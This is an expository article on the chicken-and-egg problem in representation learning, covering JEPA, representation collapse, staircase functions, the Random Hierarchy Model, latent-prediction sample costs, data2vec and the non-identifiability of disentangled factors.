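# The chicken-and-egg problem of representation learning: how a model can learn good abstract representations before its training objective can reward them

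## The circular dependence between a representation and its objective

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that deals with the internal form into which a model converts its data. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph enters a neural network as roughly 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and no single number is enough to tell whether the picture contains a dog. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer into a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, from which a simple calculation can tell a dog from a bus. That vector is the photograph's representation (also called a latent or an embedding), and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of introductory course notes, defines a representation as a function from $d$ numbers to $k$ numbers, usually with $k$ smaller than $d$, that makes later tasks easier. In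 a good representation, two photographs of golden retrievers lie close together even when their pixels differ widely. Being a retriever is an abstract feature because it stays the same when the light, angle and background change.

Nobody writes an encoder by hand. It consists of millions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start at random values. Training changes them so as to lower one number, the objective or loss, which measures how badly the network has done at some task. The standard method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight moved very slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on fresh examples:

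$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The method is local, so a feature usually develops only if the first small steps towards it already lower the loss.

Choosing the loss is easy when people have labelled the data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual one as $-\log p(Y \mid f_\theta(X))$, where the encoder $f_\theta$ converts the photograph $X$ into a representation. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label $Y$. The resulting representation keeps what that labelling task requires, but somebody has to label a million photographs first. Self-supervised learning makes the target out of the data instead. For example, a program covers part of a photograph and trains the model to predict the covered part from the rest.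 Researchers already have the whole photograph, so they don't need the prediction itself and keep only the encoder.

To test an encoder with a linear probe, researchers freeze its weights and train only a linear classifier on top of it, using labelled data. The classifier can do little more than compute weighted sums, so a high score means that the encoder has already done most of the processing needed to predict the labels. *DirectProbe* (2021) describes a learning problem as a distance from input to label, with the representation covering part of it and the classifier covering the rest. A representation identical to the label would leave no distance for the classifier to cover, but it would be useless for any other task. A probe therefore measures how accessible a feature is to a linear classifier. The raw pixels of a photograph contain all the information any encoder could extract from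 it, but a linear classifier can use very little of that information.

### A photograph with a hidden patch

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and cover a square patch that takes in the dog's head and some of the grass behind it. Call the visible part $x$ and the hidden part $y$. The encoder turns $x$ into a representation $s_x$, and a smaller network, the predictor, turns $s_x$ and the position of the patch into a guess. The loss is the average distance $D$ between the guess and a target $t$:

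$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[D(t,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x))\big]$$

*RepFlow* (2026), which trains an image encoder alongside an image generator, describes masked prediction in much this form but does not specify the target $t$. The choice of $t$ almost entirely determines what the model learns.

The obvious candidate is the pixels themselves, $t = y$, with squared error as the distance. For any fixed target and squared error, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, the best single guess is the average of all the values the target could take given what is visible. A short decomposition shows why. For a guess $a$, with every average running over the hidden patches compatible with $x$,

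$$\mathbb{E}\|y-a\|^2 = \|a-\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|y-\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\|^2 .$$

Only the first term depends on the guess. The second is the error that no predictor can remove, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and it still adds noise to every training step. The average of all possible lawns is a green blur, which is why models that make a single prediction of an image produce blurry ones, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. The more important consequence here is that squared error counts every pixel equally, so getting the right shade of green across a third of the patch can lower the loss more than correctly predicting whether the dog's mouth is open. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021) argue in *iBOT* that pixel targets therefore waste the model's capacity on fine detail and leave it weak at abstraction.

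Another network could supply the target. If the output of a previously trained network $h$ ignores blades of grass, then the new model can predict $t = h(y)$ without having to predict them. BEiT, an image model from 2021, works this way. Its pretrained tokenizer sorts image patches into a fixed set of categories, and BEiT predicts the category of each hidden patch. But the tokenizer needed its own objective and a dataset of 250 million images, and Zhou and colleagues found that its categories captured mostly low-level, local detail. A target from another network is only as abstract as that network's training made it, so someone still has to decide what the earlier network should learn to predict.

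The remaining option is to use the model's own features as the target, $t = \mathrm{Enc}(y)$. This needs no outside network, and the target can become more abstract as the encoder improves. But at the first step the weights are random and the target is a scramble of the pixels, so learning to predict it teaches the model almost nothing about dogs. The scramble does keep some useful information. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) reports that untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, produce poor features that still score far above chance on standard tests. However, the loss above does not guarantee that training will build on this information.

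Learning a good representation requires an objective that rewards predicting what matters in a hidden image patch, such as whether a dog's mouth is open. But writing that objective requires a representation that already encodes such features. Pixel targets avoid this circular dependence by leaving abstract features out of the objective. When the targets come from another network, the problem arises earlier, in that network's training, and when they come from the model's own features, it arises during the current training run.

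### LeCun's case for predicting representations

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) argued for learned targets. He starts from the fact that the world is only partly predictable, so any video clip has infinitely many plausible continuations. A language model handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but Dawid and LeCun point out that doing the same for every possible next frame of a video is infeasible. Most decisions do not require it either. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork in the road, the car's position, orientation and speed matter, as does whether it goes left or right, but the trees along the road and the texture of the pavement do not. He concludes that a model should first encode the future, dropping such details, and then predict what is left.

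The design he proposed for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns $x$ into $s_x$ and another turns $y$ into $s_y$. The two may share weights or differ entirely, for instance when $x$ is video and $y$ is sound. A predictor then estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$, and the error in that estimate is the quantity to minimise:

$$E_w(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

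LeCun calls $E_w$ an energy, a number that is low when $x$ and $y$ fit together; $w$ stands for all the weights. The auxiliary variable $z$ carries information about $y$ that $x$ does not contain. The model computes the energy for the possible values of $z$ and keeps the value that gives the lowest energy, which is $F_w(x,y) = \min_z E_w(x,y,z)$. At the fork, $z$ might be a single bit for left or right.

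In the dog example, the design can handle uncertainty in two ways. First, the encoder of the hidden patch can map every arrangement of grass to the same $s_y$, so that the grass no longer contributes any error. Second, $z$ can encode whether the mouth is open. The drawback is that such a model cannot easily draw the missing patch.

Many working versions are simpler. The loss in *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) omits $z$ and is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations, $\|\mathrm{Pred}(s_x) - s_y\|^2$, with $s_y$ held fixed during each weight update. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known image version, I-JEPA, in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*. From each image they drew four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the image, removed any overlap with these blocks from the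 visible part, and gave the predictor no information about each block except its position.

The I-JEPA paper also tested LeCun's argument fairly directly, by changing what the model predicted. With labels for 1 per cent of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, a linear probe reached 66.9 per cent accuracy when the model had predicted representations and 40.7 per cent when it had predicted pixels, although the pixel version had trained for longer. That gap overstates the advantage of predicting representations, because the pixel version was a variant designed for the paper. The masked autoencoder (MAE), a method built to predict pixels, came much closer in the same paper. With all the labels, a probe on a network of the same size scored 76.0 per cent for MAE and 77.5 for I-JEPA. On counting objects in synthetic scenes, MAE scored higher, by 90.5 to 86.7. Pixel prediction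 evidently does produce abstract features, but MAE took 1,600 passes through the data where I-JEPA took 600. The evidence for this saving in training is stronger than the evidence for any claim that pixels cannot teach abstraction.

A weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that whatever is hard to predict can be discarded. This is harmless for grass, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is also hard to predict, and a driver's representation must include her. LeCun's reply is that the variable $z$ can represent such events, and that training should keep $s_x$ and $s_y$ as informative as possible about $x$ and $y$, so that the encoder does not discard information just to make prediction easier. But the energy contains only the prediction error, so something else in training must keep the representations informative.

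### Two difficulties

When the prediction target is fixed, as pixels are, an objective can favour an abstract feature yet give gradient descent no detectable push towards it. Recognising that a dog is a retriever helps a model predict hidden pixels, since a retriever's muzzle is golden, so the loss rewards it. But the model can gain much more from learning colour and texture. And until earlier layers respond to edges, fur and ears, hardly any small change to the weights will make the network respond to breeds.

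A learned target creates a different problem, because the model can reach the lowest possible error with a worthless representation. If the encoders produce the same vector $c$ for every photograph and the predictor always returns $c$, the error is $D(c,c) = 0$ on every example. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeCun observes that a pixel predictor cannot fail in this way, because the data fix the target and a constant guess will be wrong about most photographs. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) call preventing collapse the key challenge in training JEPAs. Their general form of the loss adds a penalty on uninformative representations to the prediction error.

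Solving either problem tends to cause the other. A fixed target rules out the constant solution, but unless the target is already abstract, the training signal for abstraction is weak again. A target that changes with the model can become abstract, but it can also collapse to a constant that carries no information about the input.

Researchers in several fields have described this circular dependence in different ways. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, contrasted classification, where the objective is clearly to make fewer mistakes, with representation learning, where the objective is far removed from the eventual use. They compared the problem to credit assignment in reinforcement learning, where a program must work out which of its earlier actions earned a later reward. In clustering, a model needs features that make similar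 photographs look alike before it can group them, but the groups would be a natural guide to learning those features. *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (2015) asked whether a method could learn the features and the groups together, and *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) had the same aim.

Zhou and colleagues identified this circular dependence in vision by comparing images with text. Counting how often character sequences occur is enough to split text into meaningful pieces, so a language model has sensible targets from the start. Images are continuous and have no such pieces. An image tokenizer must itself learn visual meaning, which is also what the model that learns from it is supposed to learn, so Zhou and colleagues trained the two together.

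Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, adds a further dependence. The photographs in the example were given in advance, but an agent that learns from a camera gathers its own images, and which ones it gathers depends on where it goes. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) called this a "chicken and egg problem" in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations*. Rewards alone are too scarce to train an encoder efficiently, so the agent must explore. There are far too many possible images for it to see them all, so it needs a representation that can tell a new situation from a familiar one. But if a robot has only filmed one room, its encoder is fitted to that room and may not distinguish the corridor outside from the room.

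## Why abstract features give almost no learning signal at first

An early experiment with a shape puzzle showed how little a fixed target can push a network towards abstract features. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) generated black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing three small figures called pentominoes. Each figure had one of ten shapes and one of two sizes, was rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, and sat in one of 64 blocks. The label was 1 if all three figures had the same shape and 0 otherwise, so guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

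With 80,000 training images, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and standard neural networks all had test errors within about one percentage point of 50 per cent. Gülçehre and Bengio then built a two-part network. The first part processes each block separately, and the second combines the 64 results. They trained the first part to name the shape in each block, then trained the second part on the puzzle. The test error fell to 3.1 per cent with 40,000 images and 0.01 per cent with 80,000.

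Each half of the problem is easy to learn on its own. The first part learned the shapes perfectly in a single pass through 40,000 images, and a small network that received the shapes directly solved the puzzle without error. Learning becomes hard when both halves must be trained from one yes-or-no label. If all shapes are equally common, knowing the shape of one figure doesn't help predict whether the three match. A partly trained shape detector therefore lowers the loss only if the network can already compare shapes across blocks. The hints were needed only at the start. After one pass with them, training on the puzzle label alone brought the test error to zero by the eighteenth pass.

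Both the original experiments and later work weaken the claim that networks need hints. In the original experiments, the two-part network without hints reached an error of 12.4 per cent with 80,000 images, and a larger, carefully tuned version reached 6.7 per cent. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the puzzle completely with a small generic network, newer training methods and 486,000 images. With 80,000 images, their error was 1 per cent. When they reproduced the older network, it also made progress if trained for more than 1,000 passes, so the signal was very weak but not absent.

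Ramapuram and Webb also made a harder puzzle, in which a network must tell whether eight symbols of four kinds form matching pairs. ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 79 per cent accuracy after 100 million training images. A network they designed to add up local features across the whole image reached 100 per cent.

### Staircase functions

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied the same difficulty in a function simple enough to analyse. The input is a list of 30 random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the network has to learn the product of ten of them, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. Flipping any one of the ten reverses the sign of the product, so a feature that ignores even one of them has zero correlation with the product. A network that has found nine of the ten inputs therefore still predicts no better than chance, and there are about 30 million possible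 sets of ten.

They then added all the shorter products to the function:

$$S_{10}(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

The last term of $S_{10}$ is the product that the network made no progress on alone, and it has the same weight as before. Yet the same five-layer network with the same settings learned $S_{10}$ almost perfectly. Measurements during training showed that it learned the terms in order, from shortest to longest.

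The order matters because each term needs only one more factor than the term before it. Suppose that a network already computes $u = x_1x_2$. A neuron that squares a sum can then produce the next product, since $u$ and $x_3$ are both +1 or −1:

$$(u + x_3)^2 = 2 + 2x_1x_2x_3$$

Someone searching for the ten inputs one at a time would try at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates instead of 30 million combinations.

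Abbe and colleagues proved a general version of this for functions in which every term with two or more factors has a companion term with one factor fewer. The time and data needed to learn these functions grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and terms. However, the proof covers a network of squaring neurons trained one at a time, layer by layer. For an ordinary network trained all at once, their evidence is experimental. They also conjecture that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn a long staircase if its lower steps are removed.

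### A grammar with hidden levels

Photographs probably lie between a bare product and a full staircase. A golden muzzle, for example, is some evidence of a retriever. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model, for studying questions such as how much data a network needs before it can detect such evidence. Researchers know every abstract feature in the data because they build those features in themselves.

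The model has one visible level and $L$ hidden levels above it, and each level has its own $v$ symbols. Each hidden symbol expands into an ordered group, or tuple, of $s$ symbols from the level below, and it has $m$ equally likely expansions. In an image, the top symbol might stand for a class such as "dog", which expands into a head, a body and a background, and the head expands into ears, eyes and a muzzle. The head's $m$ expansions are different ways of drawing it. A program picks the expansion rules at random once and keeps them fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so a tuple always identifies its parent, the symbol it came from.

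Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, illustrate the model with a grammar that has $L = 2$, $v = 2$, $m = 2$ and $s = 3$. In their grammar $\alpha$ expands into $aab$ or $aba$, and $a$ into 000 or 101. With one possible choice for the remaining rules, the whole grammar is:

$$\alpha \to aab \mid aba \qquad\quad \beta \to bbb \mid bba$$
$$a \to 000 \mid 101 \qquad\quad b \to 011 \mid 110$$

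To generate a string, the program picks $\alpha$ or $\beta$ at random, say $\alpha$. It expands $\alpha$ into $aba$, and then expands each letter into three digits, which might give 101 011 000. The grammar can produce 32 of the 512 possible strings of nine digits. A model trained on these strings receives only the digits and has to discover that 000 and 101 are both expansions of $a$. Tuples that share a parent are called synonyms.

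Replacing a triple with its synonym doesn't change the distribution of the rest of the string. For example, if a string begins with 000 or 101, the first triple comes from $a$, so the top symbol is $\alpha$ and the second triple comes from $a$ or $b$ equally often. The fifth digit, which is the middle digit of the second triple, is therefore 1 half the time after either triple. If a string begins with 011 or 110, the first triple comes from $b$, so the top symbol is $\beta$, the second triple always comes from $b$, and the fifth digit is always 1. These frequencies are enough to sort the four triples into their two groups without any knowledge of the grammar.

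In general, let $T$ be a tuple and $Z$ something else in the data, such as a label or a distant symbol. Their correlation is

$$C_Z(\nu, z) = P[T=\nu,\ Z=z] - P[T=\nu]\,P[Z=z].$$

If $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are synonyms, then $C_Z(\nu,z) = C_Z(\nu',z)$ for every value $z$, because $Z$ depends on the tuple only through its parent. Learning the grammar amounts to grouping tuples with equal correlations. Once a model has grouped the triples above, it can replace nine digits with three letters and look for the next level in the shorter string.

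### Why each unresolved rule multiplies the data by m

In the small grammar, the frequencies differ by as much as "half the time" and "always". These differences shrink as the grammar gets more levels and more expansions per symbol. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out how quickly they shrink for a network that learns from class labels.

Within one class, a tuple at a given place in the string results from $L$ successive choices, each among $m$ expansions. That makes $m^L$ routes down the tree, which lead to $mv$ possible tuples, so each tuple has $m^L/(mv)$ routes on average. The rules are random, so some tuples get more routes than others, but the relative differences shrink as the number of routes grows, as the proportion of heads does when someone tosses a coin more often. The signal, meaning the typical relative difference in how often tuples occur in a class, is therefore

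$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

An extra level multiplies the number of routes by $m$ and so divides the signal by $\sqrt{m}$. The network does not have the true frequencies, only counts from $P$ training strings. With $n_c$ classes, a given tuple turns up in a given class about $P/(n_c m v)$ times, and chance alone makes such counts vary by

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

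The signal becomes detectable when it equals the noise, which happens at $P \approx n_c m^L$ samples. The noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so a signal $\sqrt{m}$ times weaker takes $m$ times as many samples to detect.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured how many samples a deep network needed to bring its error below a tenth of the error from guessing, and the number closely matched this estimate of $n_c m^L$. For a grammar with three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per level, and eight expansions per symbol, each a pair of symbols, the formula gives 4,096 samples out of nearly 17 million possible strings. Two-layer networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings. At about the number of samples where the deep networks learned the task, exchanging synonyms also stopped changing their internal vectors, which suggests that the networks were grouping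 synonyms.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that these correlations are the training signal. Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every tuple was equally common in every class, but kept the hierarchy. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings, especially with more than two symbols per level. The simplest version of this altered grammar is a product of +1s and −1s, the same function that the network of Abbe and colleagues had failed to learn.

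Experiments and an informal argument supported the formula $n_c m^L$, but it had been proved only for one gradient step in a very simple network. Korchinski and colleagues say that *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved it for gradient descent over many steps.

### Three kinds of target

The same reasoning gives the number of samples needed for any prediction target. Korchinski and colleagues count the rules on the path through the tree from a tuple to the target. Each rule the model has not yet learned multiplies the number of samples needed by $m$.

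A class label sits at the top of the tree, so the path from it to a visible tuple crosses all $L$ levels. This makes the first learning step the hardest, and the model needs about $m^L$ training examples per class.

The first hidden level is easier to learn for a model that predicts masked tokens, the symbols of the visible string. The nearest useful token belongs to a cousin tuple, which has a different parent but the same grandparent. The path from this token to the target involves three rules, one that expands the grandparent into the two parents and one for each parent. Learning the first hidden level therefore takes about $vm^3$ samples. At the next level, the model has to group tuples of first-level symbols, but its target is still a token at the bottom of the tree, so the path is one rule longer. In general, learning the symbols of hidden level $\ell$ takes about $vm^{\ell+2}$ samples.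 The highest level that a model can recover without labels is $L-1$, so it needs about $vm^{L+1}$ samples in total.

Predicting latents keeps the path short. Once a model has found the symbols of one level, they can serve as both its input and its target. The cousin tuple is then again three rules away, and the cost of every level is about $vm^3$. With ten symbols per level and five expansions per symbol, ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are:

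| What the model predicts | Samples needed | Five levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | $m^L$ per class | 3,125 per class | about 9.8 million per class |
| Hidden tokens | $vm^{L+1}$ | 156,250 | about 488 million |
| Its own latents | $vm^3$ | 1,250 | 1,250 |

The advantage over token prediction is $m^{L-2}$, so there is none in a grammar with two levels, and in this example it grows by a factor of five with each further level. These figures show how training requirements grow, but they don't predict the reduction in an actual training run because they omit constants that can differ between methods.

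### Clustering one level at a time

To show that $vm^3$ samples can be enough, Korchinski and colleagues first used an algorithm with no neural network in it, called iterative latent clustering. It starts from the visible strings and works up the tree:

1. Cut each string into tuples of $s$ symbols.
2. For each distinct tuple, count how often each symbol appears at a fixed place in its cousin tuple. The resulting list of $v$ frequencies is the tuple's context vector.
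3. Sort the $vm$ context vectors into $v$ clusters, putting similar vectors together.
4. Replace each tuple with the number of its cluster, and repeat the procedure on the shorter strings.

In the nine-digit example, the first round replaces 000 and 101 with 1, and 011 and 110 with 2. The string 101 011 000 becomes 1 2 1, which is $aba$ with different symbols.

A short calculation shows where $vm^3$ comes from. With $P$ samples, each of the $vm$ tuples appears about $P/(vm)$ times, so its measured context vector is off by about $\sqrt{vm/P}$. The true vectors of different parents are about $1/m$ apart. Clustering works when the error is smaller than the gap:

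$$\sqrt{\frac{vm}{P}} \lesssim \frac{1}{m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P \gtrsim vm^3$$

The same strings serve for every round. After relabelling they look like strings from a grammar with one level fewer and the same $v$ and $m$, so the next round is no harder. The theorem that makes this precise requires, apart from a smaller term,

$$P \ge C\,\frac{vm^3}{1-f}\,\log\frac{Lvm}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $f$ is the fraction of possible tuples that the grammar allows. Depth enters only through the logarithm. In the example above, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, going from five levels to ten raises the bound by about 7 per cent.

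The proof assumes that all allowed tuples are about equally common, that different parents have context vectors at least about $1/m$ apart, and that the clustering step succeeds whenever the errors are small compared with the gaps between vectors. Korchinski and colleagues justify the gap by calculating the vectors' typical size and arguing informally that random rules should point them in unrelated directions. They therefore prove the result for grammars that meet these conditions, and argue that typical random grammars do. Their simulations agree with the result. In grammars with five levels, the number of samples needed grew as $m^{3.1 \pm 0.3}$.

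Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the algorithm cannot recover the top symbols, because nothing in an unlabelled string shows which of the highest tuples belong to the same class. Learning the classes therefore also takes roughly $vm$ labelled examples, or 50 in the example with ten symbols and five expansions. The method fails completely when $f = 1$, because the grammar then allows every tuple, so all strings are equally likely and no part of a string helps to predict another, although labels still provide a signal.

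### A network that clusters its own predictions

Korchinski and colleagues next built the stacked latent-clustering network, a neural network that learns by the same steps. It has one module for each hidden level below the top, and each module has a predictor and a clusterer. The predictor replaces the counting. It takes a tuple and outputs probabilities for the symbols in its cousin tuples. The clusterer turns those probabilities into a soft label, a list of weights over possible categories, and passes it to the next module as a symbol.

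The clusterer needs a loss that puts synonyms in the same category without being told how many categories there are. For two tuples $i$ and $j$, let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of their predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $q_i$ and $q_j$ be their soft labels. With the published settings, the main part of the loss is

$$\|q_i - q_j\|^2\,\max(0,\ S_{ij} - 0.8)\ +\ 0.5\;(q_i \cdot q_j)\,(1 - S_{ij}).$$

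The first term penalises different labels for tuples whose predictions are very similar, and the second penalises overlapping labels for tuples whose predictions differ. Without the second term, the clusterer could put everything in one category. If it instead gave each synonym its own category, the next module's vocabulary would be $m$ times larger, which would make its prediction task intractable.

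The network needed a number of samples proportional to about $m^{2.9}$, which is compatible with $m^3$, when trained by gradient descent on grammars with four levels. The number of samples did not change noticeably between three levels and seven. Each module began to improve once the module below it had formed good clusters, much as Abbe and colleagues had seen the terms of a staircase appear in order. The designers gave the network help that natural data would not provide by setting the tuple length and the number of modules to match the grammar.

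It is also vulnerable to collapse. The prediction targets normally came from a moving-average teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the network. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the teacher but still let the clustering loss adjust the predictor, the representations collapsed, because trivial predictions are the easiest to cluster. A stop-gradient between the predictor and the clusterer prevented this. With stop-gradients, each part could learn from its own loss alone, and the number of samples needed still grew as $vm^3$.

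### Data2vec, phase by phase

Practical systems do not have a separate module for each level of an unknown grammar. Data2vec, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues introduced in 2022 for speech, images and text, trains a single network to predict its own representations. A student network receives an input with some positions masked, and a teacher network receives the whole input. At each masked position, the student predicts the average of the activations in the teacher's last several layers. The teacher's weights are again a moving average of the student's.

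Korchinski and colleagues argue that this procedure learns the grammar one level at a time without being told to. In their account, the teacher starts with random weights, which scramble its input. But in data2vec's type of network each layer adds its result to what it received, so a trace of the original token survives to the last layer. The student's best prediction of the target is the target's average given the visible context, and predicting that average well includes predicting the masked token from its neighbours. This is the step of ordinary token prediction that needs the fewest samples, so about $vm^3$ samples are enough for the student to group the visible tuples and represent the first hidden level.

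The teacher is then updated with the student's new weights, so its output contains some information about first-level symbols as well as tokens. To predict these symbols, the student can use the first-level symbols it now computes for the visible context. It is again predicting a symbol from a cousin tuple three rules away, and about $vm^3$ samples are enough to find the second level. The next teacher update adds second-level symbols to the target, and the process repeats for each higher level of the tree. Every phase can use the same training set.

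In symbols, the target at position $i$ once the network has learned $\ell$ levels is

$$Y_i = F_i(S) + \sum_{a=0}^{\ell} B_a\, e_{z_i^{(a)}} + \text{residual}.$$

$S$ is the visible input, and $F_i(S)$ is the part of the target that depends only on it. The symbol $z_i^{(a)}$ is $a$ levels above the masked position, $e$ turns it into a vector with a single 1, and $B_a$ is a matrix that maps that vector into the target. The account assumes that the target has this form and keeps different symbols distinguishable. Korchinski and colleagues checked that linear probes could read the hidden symbols from the teacher's output. The account also assumes that gradient descent finds any correlation that stands out from the noise. Earlier experiments and calculations for single gradient steps support this, but it has not been proved for data2vec. Korchinski and colleagues also replace the teacher's continuous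 drift with separate phases, so the account is an argument under assumptions, unlike the proof for the clustering algorithm.

On grammars with four levels, the number of samples data2vec needed grew as $m^{2.8}$ (uncertainty +0.3/−0.4), which supports the predicted $m^3$. The same network trained to predict masked tokens followed the steeper $m^5$ growth expected for token prediction, although Korchinski and colleagues ran this comparison with only one random seed. They also exchanged synonyms at each hidden level below the top and found that data2vec's internal vectors came to represent them alike, again after a number of samples proportional to $vm^3$. All these experiments used four levels, so they do not directly test whether data2vec's sample requirement stays constant in deeper grammars.

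The account also explains why data2vec need not collapse while it is still learning. As long as the teacher's output contains information that the student cannot yet predict well, the best prediction varies with the input, so a constant representation would give a higher error. This protection depends on the teacher lagging far enough behind for the student to learn a new level between updates. Korchinski and colleagues note that once the student has learned the last level, the target gains no new information, and the network could collapse late in training.

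### From the grammar to natural data

Leading language models train on $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens, more than 100,000 times what a child encounters before reaching adult competence. This difference motivated Korchinski and colleagues, and their theory offers one possible reason for it, but we can't tell from an artificial grammar how much of the difference the theory explains.

The grammar is simpler than language in ways that help the method. Its tree has the same shape for every string, so a model can always cut the string at the right places, whereas English sentences vary in length and structure. Each tuple has only one possible parent, while a word like "bank" can mean a riverside or a business. The grammar also has no recursion, whereas an English clause can contain another clause. Korchinski and colleagues list all three as limits. They also cite Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026),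 who derive sample counts for less regular trees, but in supervised learning.

A less obvious simplification is that every level has the same number of symbols and expansions. The proof uses this when it treats the relabelled strings as a shallower copy of the original problem. If abstract features in real images had many more variants than edges and textures, the higher levels would presumably be harder to learn, even for a model that predicts latents. Predicting latents could still be much more efficient than predicting tokens, but the difficulty would no longer be the same at every level.

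Before the work on latents, Cagnetta and colleagues had roughly compared the grammar with real images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they assumed three levels and 5 to 15 expansions per feature. With these values, their formula for labels gives about 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to what modern networks need. The agreement is weak evidence because nobody has measured the number of levels or expansions in photographs, and the formula is very sensitive to both.

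The analysis of data2vec is also relevant to H-JEPA, LeCun's 2022 proposal to stack several JEPAs so that each one predicts at a more abstract level than the last. If a single network that predicts its own representations already learns increasingly abstract ones, stacking is largely redundant. Korchinski and colleagues observe that the few stacked versions they found brought moderate improvements at best. The conclusion that stacking is largely redundant extends an analysis of data2vec on an artificial grammar to a different family of models, so systems such as the H-JEPA of October 2026 are a better test of it than the theory is.

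Korchinski and colleagues propose a direct experiment that would train data2vec and a next-token predictor with the same architecture on text training sets of different sizes. Their theory predicts that the two models will differ sharply on small training sets and learn the same representations once the training set is very large.

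## Supplying a ready-made representation

An obvious way around the circular dependence is to give the model a good representation before training begins. People can design it or label the concepts it should contain, or an encoder trained earlier on another task can provide it. In each case the target is fixed, so a constant output no longer gives zero error. It is still an open question whether such a target can be abstract enough for the model to learn the features that matter.

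### Features and labels from people

Early self-supervised methods relied on tasks that researchers invented. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) mentions networks trained to reorder shuffled patches, colour in grey photographs, or predict how far a photograph had been rotated. Researchers chose each task by guessing what a network would have to learn to solve it. To detect that a dog is upside down, for example, a network needs some representation of where a dog's legs normally are.

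People can also define the target itself with a formula. The developers of the Vision Transformer, the type of network used in most of the work below, trained it to predict the coarsely rounded average colour of each hidden patch. In results listed by Bao and colleagues, a network with 86 million weights reached 77.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with no earlier training, 79.9 per cent after predicting colours in 300 million photographs, and 84.0 per cent after learning human labels for 14 million. An average colour is simpler than a patch of pixels but hardly more abstract, which may be why predicting it helped so little. The measured benefit of earlier training also depends on the comparison, because a better training recipe called DeiT brought a network of the same size to 83.1 per cent without any.

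People can label intermediate concepts as well as whole images. The shape hints in the pentomino puzzle were labels of this kind, but Gülçehre and Bengio knew which concept to label because they had designed the puzzle. Someone could label ears and muzzles in photographs, though this would be expensive. When people cannot interpret the data by eye, they may not know which intermediate concepts would be useful.

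### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the true factors

Researchers therefore hoped to find the underlying concepts without labels. Suppose a few independent factors, such as the size of a dog and the brightness of the light, determine each image. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers depends on a single factor, so that brightening the light changes only one number. An algorithm that found such factors in unlabelled images would provide ideal targets for other models. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no algorithm can find them for arbitrary data.

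Two Gaussian variables are enough to show why. Let $z_1$ be the dog's size and $z_2$ the brightness, both measured from their averages, independent, and following the standard bell curve. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees:

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

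The sum of squares is unchanged, so the new pair has the same density as the old one and its two variables are again independent. We can also calculate $z_1$ and $z_2$ from $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. The photographs could therefore come from a process that draws a size and a brightness and produces the image, or from one that draws $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, converts them to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then produces the image. Both processes generate the same photographs equally often.

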